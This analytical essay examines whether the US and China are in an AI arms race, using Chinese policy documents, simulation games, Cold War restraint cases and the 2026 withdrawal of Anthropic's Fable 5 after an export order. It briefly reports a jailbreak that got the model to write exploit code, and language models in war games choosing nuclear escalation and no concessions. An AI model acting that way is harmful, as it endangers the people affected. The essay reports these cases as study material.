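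These statements show that American officials are thinking about China, but also that mentioning China helps win arguments in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of companies using the race to oppose regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that Chinese leaders were determined to overtake America by 2030, and warned that a patchwork of AI rules would slow innovation. Google described a global competition and asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. The tactic predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

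A company that wants fewer rules, or a politician who dislikes regulation, would warn of a race with China whether or not there was one. But these warnings can still affect policy. When Trump returned to office, he cancelled Biden's executive order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. A government that loosens rules for fear of China is responding to China, even if the companies that encouraged the fear had other motives.

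Chinese leaders also speak of competition. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In the party newspaper, Wen Gao, a prominent computer scientist, has described AI as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. Abiri thinks fear of falling behind has also weakened Chinese regulation in a "comparable, though not identical" way. For example, the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a plan to license every service in advance but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

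A country can want to lead in AI without wanting to be the first to build a superintelligence. The official title of Xi's 2025 Politburo session called for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and the government's main plan that year, "AI Plus", had the same focus. The State Council published it in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. A country could meet the plan's best-known targets without having the world's best model, since they are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

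China's other large plan of 2025, which the government presented in Shanghai in July, dealt with global governance. It called for international cooperation on safety, shared standards and help for developing countries, but did not propose a limit on how capable AI may become. The plan was also a bid for influence over the rules, so it is consistent with China wanting to compete as well as wanting to cooperate.

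The contrast with the United States is easy to exaggerate. Despite its title, the American plan also covers adoption, data centres and exports at length. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and DeepSeek says so openly. The models that would help a factory are largely the ones a company would improve on its way to AGI, so a policy of wide use still funds progress at the frontier.

Public documents suggest that the Chinese government wants self-reliance and wide use of AI, and they show little sign of a state programme to reach superintelligence before the Americans. A secret programme might exist, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from its messages and rules because its internal debates are closed. But an analyst who relied on that possibility would need other evidence for it.

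### How China hears American calls to slow down

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development. This rebuffed the people calling for a slowdown, though the published remarks don't include an explicit refusal to slow down.

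Qi interviewed several Chinese commentators who were blunter. They thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and the Americans who refused to both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies call for a slowdown when they find it harder to stay ahead. He predicted that none would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them a decisive lead.

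The Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts shows what the authorities are willing to see in print, which may differ from what they believe. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay asked for a slower pace along with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and a Chinese reader could reasonably notice that those last two measures would hold back only China.

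This matters for *k*, because China can respond only to the American effort it perceives. If Beijing takes a call for restraint as a trick, it has no reason to ease its own effort. An actual halt would be more persuasive than a call for one, especially if China could verify it. But if Washington tightened export controls during the halt, as it might well do to protect its lead, Chinese officials would have more reason to think the aim was containment.

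### Whose money it is

Arms races usually raise military spending. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at CNAS, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget of around a trillion dollars. That is about $10 billion, somewhat less than Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. The figure may miss AI spending within larger weapons programmes, and China's armed forces publish nothing comparable. Still, a country in an all-out military AI race would probably spend more than 1% of its defence budget on AI. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", meaning one won by the side whose armed forces learn to use the technology well.

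Most of the effort comes from companies. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that the leading developers pursue profit and do not build weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. The Cairo Review similarly says that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models have little or no connection to the military. *AI and Arms Races* adds that AI statistics are so numerous that a careful selection can support almost any story about who is winning.

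The line between business and state is less clear than this suggests. Google has dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and the American government now wants commercial models throughout its armed forces. Chinese companies are less free to refuse their government. But the source of the money is still some evidence of motive. If China's AI industry vanished, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google, and it would probably spend nearly as much. If America's vanished, the same would be true of DeepSeek and its domestic rivals. Much of the apparent race between the two countries is a race among companies inside each of them, which would make *k* small on both sides.

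Losing a lead in AI can do harm even without an arms race, because commercial competition can also change the balance of power. Scharre, in a passage that CNAS (2021) reprinted, uses the industrial revolution as an example. In 1790, Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900, Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. European factory owners did not need to be in an arms race with China for this to happen.

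Nuclear weapons are one reason to think history would not repeat itself so brutally. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and University of Pennsylvania volume (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power. To disarm its opponent, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, using a plan it could never test. Its missile defences would have to stop nearly every missile, including those that arrive by other routes. If Fearon is right, a strategic loss to China would be serious for the United States but not fatal, and *D* in the cost model should be well below the cost of a catastrophe.

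### Why scholars disagree

Scharre (2021) wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "there is no AI arms race." He was answering a fear that had been common since 2015, when prominent researchers warned that a global race in autonomous weapons would become virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with them. He still thought military competition in AI was dangerous, because armed forces might lose control of their systems or find that war moved too fast for humans to follow. If they *believed* they were in an arms race, they might also skip tests and deploy unsafe AI.

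Abiri lists several later doubters, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* about the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but thinks dropping safety rules would not help a country win it, partly because rivals catch up within months. If so, belief in the race does harm even when the race is real.

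The Cairo Review calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its account, people who worried about the misuse of AI first saw chips as a way to control dangerous development by anyone. American policymakers then applied the idea mainly to China, because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. The resulting controls gave China a reason to become independent and to distrust American motives. As an example of this shift, the essay cites Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes but by 2025 was a leading supporter of winning it.

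That essay says little about China's own part in the rivalry, perhaps because its author strongly opposes export controls. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

Writers who see a race forming often mean something different from what Scharre denied. The editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues expect the race between leading AI powers to intensify, yet later in their introduction write "if there is a nation-state AGI race". They did not ask contributors to use a particular definition of a race, and they mention an article in which two RAND authors count five races between the United States and China. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is mainly worried about speed. He says competition is already making companies cut corners on safety, and he expects this to become more dangerous as governments adopt AI for national security.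 Both claims could be true even if no government ever responded to another.

Sarah Kreps explains how a race could start from uncertainty alone. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that measures one state takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe. If they can't tell whether the measures are defensive, they assume the worst and build up too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. AI worsens this problem because progress happens in private code and data, whereas states can count each other's missiles by satellite. Kreps concludes that fast development would be safer than slow as long as each side could observe the other's progress, because it would shorten the period of guessing. That condition is hard to meet because it requires openness that rivals usually give up when they start to race.

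Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of war more than its actual capabilities do. He also raises the possibility that China is content to be a "fast follower", which might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and try to put the technology to better use. This fits China's emphasis on applications and its heavy reliance on distillation. A fast follower responds to the leader, but unusually, it benefits from the leader's progress and has less to copy if the leader stops.

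### What happens when people play the race out

A few researchers have tried to learn about an AI race by simulating one. The largest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three organisers observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

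Each team has a budget and scores for its military, cyber and diplomatic power. Each turn, it takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and chooses which AI research to fund. All teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they may keep some moves secret. Research moves a team up a ladder of technologies towards AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

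In the games, companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. Governments supported their own country's companies in most games and competed directly in a large minority. Teams stole each other's models, broke agreements and, when about to lose, sometimes attacked the winner. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the organisers explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI safety.

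Some groups did pause before anyone had built AGI, and those games often ended better. This suggests that people may find it easier to stop when they are still some way from winning than when they are about to win. That would be a reason to decide in advance what should trigger a halt.

But the game is weak evidence that real states would race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it to resemble a race, giving players victory conditions and making AI progress faster than they expected in reality. They also designed it so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. These patterns in the results therefore partly reflect the game's design.

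The players were not much like the leaders they portrayed. Most of the games took place online or in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, and none took place in China. Players usually depicted the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but this is evidence about the players rather than the governments. The organisers noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

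The records are also incomplete, since organisers filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 games. The rest depends on the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, as they acknowledge.

### When language models play the leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

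Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model used any of them in 329 turns of play. The mildest action any model chose, returning to the starting position, made up about 7% of all choices. Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice and once because Gemini chose it.

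GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. If states behaved the same way, the belief that an AI race had a finishing line would itself be dangerous, because a country that expected to lose everything on a certain date would have little reason to hold back before then. However, the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the plot.

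The simulation is even weaker evidence about an AI arms race than the role-playing games. Its scenarios borrowed from the Cold War and had nothing to do with building AI. The models had no citizens, colleagues or generals to answer to, and no lives depended on their choices. Behaviour also varied greatly between models, so the results are little guide to the situation that states are in. In an earlier study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents.

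Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave an imaginary US–China crisis to language models and to human national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to expect real leaders to be more willing to back down than the models in Payne's study were.

Such simulations would become more relevant if governments took advice from language models in a crisis. A president deciding whether to halt American AI might ask a model how China would respond. If the model's reasoning never includes making a concession, it may wrongly predict that China wouldn't make one either.

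### What this means for a country that might stop

The evidence points to commercial competition within both countries, retaliation between the two governments over chips, and a strong American belief in a race to superintelligence that China's public plans don't clearly reflect. This is only partly reassuring for a country thinking of stopping alone, though people who doubt the arms race often treat it as reassuring.

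The invented numbers from earlier show why. Suppose Chinese progress keeps pace with Chinese effort, and the United States starts with a seven-month lead and then stops for six months. For simplicity, the table ignores the effect of China having no new American models to copy.

| Why China is building AI | What China does during the stop | American lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly for its own reasons | Carries on nearly as before | 2 months |
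| Mostly because America is, and it believes the stop is real | Slows down sharply | 6 months |
| Mostly because America is, but it thinks the stop is a trick | Carries on as before | 1 month |

Stopping alone works best in the second row, where there is a true arms race and the rival trusts what it sees. If Scharre and the other doubters are right, China is closer to the first row, and an American halt would do little to slow it. But their view helps the case for stopping in one respect. A China that mainly wants better factories and hospitals is less likely to use a lead to dominate the United States, so losing the lead would do less harm.

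In the third row, each side works harder because it believes the other is racing, and neither notices when the other stops. An inspection might help more than a halt here, since it could correct the mistaken belief without either side giving up a lead. Mueller warns that correcting it may take a long time, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

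A real race and one created by belief look much the same from outside, but officials in either country should react differently to news about their rival depending on which kind they are in. If American intelligence agencies learned that Beijing had no programme to build superintelligence, and American officials then became more willing to accept limits, that would show their belief about China had been driving them. If they carried on as before, the Chinese threat was probably a convenient argument for something they wanted anyway.

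China's allocation of its chips could also show whether it is racing. It has too few, so a government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate them in one or two enormous projects, while a government interested in wide use would spread them among many companies and services. A sudden shift from spreading chips to concentrating them, soon after an American breakthrough, would be much better evidence of an arms race than any speech.

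A short American stop would test whether the two countries are in an arms race, since China would either change its plans in response or not. But companies plan large training runs and order chips months in advance, so China might show little sign of slowing down in the first few weeks even if it wanted to. The United States would have to either end the stop before it had an answer or extend it and lose more of its lead.

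## Whether rivals have answered one side's restraint in past arms races

No leading country has halted its AI work, so the closest evidence about how a rival would respond comes from arms races. Several times during the Cold War, the United States or the Soviet Union stopped testing or deploying a weapon before the other had agreed to do the same. The other side sometimes followed, sometimes carried on, and in one case secretly built the weapon its rival had given up.

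### Why restraint might work

Sarah Kreps sees a security dilemma in AI, in which one state's precautions alarm others even if nobody wants a war. Jervis (1978) explains the dilemma with two examples in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but when Britain built a navy big enough to protect its shipping, every country with a coast had reason to worry about raids. If fear drives both sides, a state that visibly holds back gives its rival less to fear and may get some restraint in return.

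The danger of restraint is misjudging the rival. British leaders in the 1930s tried to conciliate Hitler because they thought he wanted only to correct limited grievances. Jervis argues that a state can take this risk more easily if it could survive being cheated, because it has "a margin of time and error" and can wait to see what the other side does. Americans disagreed about the size of that margin when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviets got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Bessent now talks about China and AI in much the same way as those supporters.

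The psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea into a method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One state takes a small peaceful step and invites its rival to take another. In a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he said such a step should offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules, which come down to this:

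- Keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to answer an attack.
- Announce each step in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite a response without dictating what it should be.
- Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- Choose steps that the rival can easily verify, and vary them so that no single part of the defences becomes weak.
- Keep going for a considerable time without a response, but take bigger steps only after getting one.
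- Don't mix conciliatory steps with threats, because each destroys the credibility of the other.

GRIT should work best against a frightened rival and much less well against one that wants the weapon for other reasons. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubts that any reasonable American gesture could have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons, since he would never have felt safe in a world where only capitalists could build them. Jervis also warns that a rival's behaviour alone rarely reveals whether it is driven by fear or ambition, because both can lead to the same hostile acts.

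### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s, open-air nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, but said it would be free to resume if the other nuclear powers didn't stop too. The United States and Britain kept testing. But the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). President Eisenhower had seen the attraction of such a move four years earlier, when he complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

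In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his own pledge to stop testing no longer bound him because the West had kept testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through last tests that autumn, and the Soviet series ended on 3 November.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons for almost three years, though they had no treaty and no inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes how this moratorium broke down. Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though he promised to give notice before testing. France, which had never joined, had carried out four tests by April 1961. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union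 announced that it would resume testing, although neither the Americans nor the British had done so. It set off a bomb two days later, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force.

Burr and Montford say that Khrushchev was under pressure from his military and that a crisis over West Berlin was growing. The Pentagon had also been pressing for tests throughout the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks and atmospheric testing the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

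The nuclear testing moratorium is a mixed case because both sides stopped testing for nearly three years. The Soviet Union then surprised the United States by resuming, and gained a head start of a few months in atmospheric tests. This advantage was too small to threaten the American arsenal, which had remained intact.

### Kennedy's halt in June 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so." The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Khrushchev later called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Five days after the speech, according to Osgood, Khrushchev announced a halt to strategic bomber production. On 2 July he called for a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a proposal he had rejected the year before. Negotiators finished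 the treaty in ten days, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the arms control scholar Matthew Bunn, lists matching reductions that followed in the production of nuclear explosives, defence budgets and front-line troops in Central Europe. According to Russia Matters, a website about US–Russian relations, the two governments consulted informally before announcing each step but did not negotiate the details or verify the results.

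Osgood considered this the one real test of his strategy, and a success. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but the evidence that Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, gives in notes to an article on GRIT is weaker. Kennedy's papers list the book, including a copy that a man in Michigan had sent, but that doesn't prove the president read it.

It is also unclear how much the halt achieved by itself. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that the three powers had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, so they were not responding to the halt when they agreed. He and Khrushchev had been writing to each other secretly, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Khrushchev also worried that West Germany might get nuclear weapons, and an American negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to use a treaty to isolate China. The halt probably made an agreement easier for Khrushchev,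 who already had several reasons to want one.

Kennedy gave up very little in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States could still test underground, and the treaty made such tests routine. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons, though it set a precedent for later agreements. France and China didn't sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

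Negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests failed because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. Without visiting the site, the Americans could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. They lowered their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviets would allow no more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also says that Moscow feared exposing its exaggerated claims about its weapons. A trailing country may therefore refuse inspections even if it means to keep its word. China might do the same if an inspection would reveal how few AI chips it had.

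### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Soviet Union appeared to follow in 1972, when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons but has no inspection system. It then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that claimed to do civilian work.

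In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow admitted its biological weapons programme only in 1992. As Stafford and colleagues note, pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times, so the programme endangered the people it was supposed to protect.

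Nixon's decision to end the US offensive biological weapons programme was about as complete as unilateral restraint can be. Yet Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped. A rival may see a halt as a trick, and it is hard to see what would have changed the Soviets' minds without inspections on both sides.

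The United States nevertheless lost little by giving up biological weapons. Its generals had never thought much of them because they were slow and unpredictable, and its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. A country without a nuclear deterrent would have been in much greater danger.

### Gorbachev's two attempts

On 6 August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. President Reagan declined. His officials called the offer propaganda and said the United States needed tests to develop new weapons and check old ones. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

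Gorbachev followed almost all of Osgood's rules when he halted Soviet nuclear tests. He announced the moratorium, invited a response and persisted for 18 months. He also let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The American government kept testing because it wanted to test more than it wanted a ban. The moratorium may still have improved Gorbachev's reputation in the West before the two countries agreed in December 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, but nobody can say how much that mattered.

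An exchange in 1991 went much better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them. He also removed short-range nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. Even so, both countries withdrew thousands of weapons far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. Bidgood counts both Bush and Kennedy as presidents who used GRIT.

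The circumstances were unusually favourable to mutual restraint. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. Both governments feared that small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics might end up in the wrong hands, so Bush was offering Gorbachev a reason to do something already in his interest.

Jervis describes a harsher reading of these years by "revisionist" historians, who blame the Cold War mainly on the United States. They say Washington answered Gorbachev's concessions with further demands until the Soviet Union dissolved. Jervis doesn't endorse this view, and the exchange of 1991 counts against its strongest form. But Chinese leaders who believed it would have a reason to distrust an American invitation to hold back together.

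### A race against a rival who was not running

The Manhattan Project is a different kind of case because nobody held back. The United States started building an atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

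By then American leaders had new, and perhaps good, reasons to continue. They were still fighting Japan, they had spent a fortune, and some were thinking about their position against the Soviet Union. Even the chance of a worldwide disaster did not stop the work. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 Edward Teller feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the bomb was tested.

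Learning that a rival isn't racing may therefore do little to stop a programme already under way, unless the government has decided in advance which findings would make it reconsider.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the five cases in which at least one side held back. It counts the United States as the side that continued to hold back during the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

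| Case | Could the restrainer see cheating? | Could it restart quickly? | Did it keep enough weapons? | Did the rival want the weapon or tests anyway? | What the rival did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes in the air, not always underground | Within weeks underground, months in the air | Yes | Yes, by 1961 | Stopped for almost three years, then resumed without warning |
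| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it kept testing underground | Not much, since it could also test underground | Signed a treaty within eight weeks |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | No, after destroying its stocks | Yes, nuclear ones | Yes | Signed a treaty and broke it |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept testing |
| Withdrawals, 1991 | Partly | Not after destroying the weapons | Yes | No | Matched most of the steps |

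In every case, the country that showed restraint kept enough weapons to deter an attack. This explains why restraint did so little harm when the rival didn't reciprocate, though not why some rivals reciprocated and others didn't. It also means that none of the cases shows what happens to a country that gives up something it needs.

The rival's own interests fit the outcomes best. It responded well to restraint when it had little use for what it would have to give up, and badly when it had a strong use for it. This explanation is partly circular, because historians infer what governments wanted from what they did. But some cases have separate evidence of motives, such as the pressure from the Soviet military in 1961 and the fear of losing control of weapons in 1991.

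Being able to see cheating had less effect on whether a rival returned restraint than on how long the cheating could last. Reagan kept testing nuclear weapons even though he could see that Gorbachev had stopped, and the 1991 withdrawals worked with little verification. The world knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but its biological weapons programme stayed hidden for about two decades.

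These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they are a handful of well-known episodes, chosen to illustrate the argument, and they involve the same two countries. The rate would also depend on how one divides the cases. If the Soviet halt of March 1958 is a separate case, it is either a failure, since the West kept testing, or a slow success, since Eisenhower offered a moratorium five months later. Governments are also more likely to try restraint when they expect to lose little by it, so there is least evidence about restraint when they expect to lose a lot.

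### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is how well they keep their value after a country stops building. A nuclear missile built in 1963 could still destroy a city in 1970, however many missiles the other side had added. An AI model loses much of its value as a rival's models improve, so the United States could not stop in 2026 and count on its existing models to protect it for years. Its nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, which gives it some of the margin Jervis describes, but they would not deter hacking or protect American companies from better Chinese products.

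The rival's motives are also less favourable to restraint than they were with atmospheric nuclear tests. In the United States, the main supporters of those tests were the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories, whereas hospitals, factories and banks also want AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) adds that private companies lead AI development and that others can copy much of their work fairly easily, while governments closely guard nuclear weapons. China would therefore have good reasons to keep building AI during an American halt even if it felt no threat. It might more readily match a narrower promise, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, because it probably doesn't want to hand those decisions to a machine anyway.

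Cheating on an AI halt would resemble secret biological weapons work more than a secret nuclear test. A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can collect, but a forbidden training run happens inside a data center that may also run chatbots, just as a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Large training runs are still easier to detect than biological weapons work because they need so many chips.

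The ability to restart is the part of the nuclear testing precedent that applies best to AI. A country that stopped training for a few weeks would still have its chips and staff, much as the United States still had its bombs and test sites when the testing moratorium ended in 1961. But a rival can prepare in secret and resume first, as the Soviet Union did that year. In AI, a head start of a few months could be most of the American lead.

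Osgood would probably have advised against starting with a national halt. He warned that a large, sudden first step might look like a lack of confidence and encourage the opponent to be more aggressive. Under his model, the first step would be small and public. For example, the United States could announce that its companies would suspend one dangerous kind of training for a month, let foreign experts check, and invite China to do something comparable. His rule against mixing promises with threats is harder to follow, because the United States might well tighten chip controls during a pause.

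McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to try GRIT with AI, partly because it cares less about military advantage and partly because a slower race would help it keep up. But the United States and China worry mainly about each other, so European restraint would give neither of them much reason to slow down.

Bidgood, drawing on the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, also argues that a rival that matches several small concessions hasn't shown that it will match a large one, because the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. China might match a month's pause in one kind of training but still refuse to stop when it was close to overtaking the United States.

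## Whether governments and companies stop when stopping costs them

A shutdown capability is worth little if its owner won't use it when doing so is expensive. In June 2026, US government action took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work without being ordered to.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

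On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

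At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

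CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown. Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

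In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

The episode shows that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. It was an easy test, since the model didn't resist and Anthropic could control access to it. Restarting took far longer than stopping, which makes false alarms more damaging.

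Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the recall took very little away from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model that Lutnick had no power to withdraw.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to a wire report in the Miami Herald. On the other side, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control agency BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

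The recall led Anthropic to train a new, stronger filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company could probably have done this with the model still on sale, but it is harder to know whether it would have done so as quickly.

### The law behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, according to Just Security. But this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

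The letter cited a section of a 2018 export law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for worrying about those services, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

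It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights. BIS's past advice on cloud software suggests that it does not, and the agency's November rule on rented chips faces the same difficulty.

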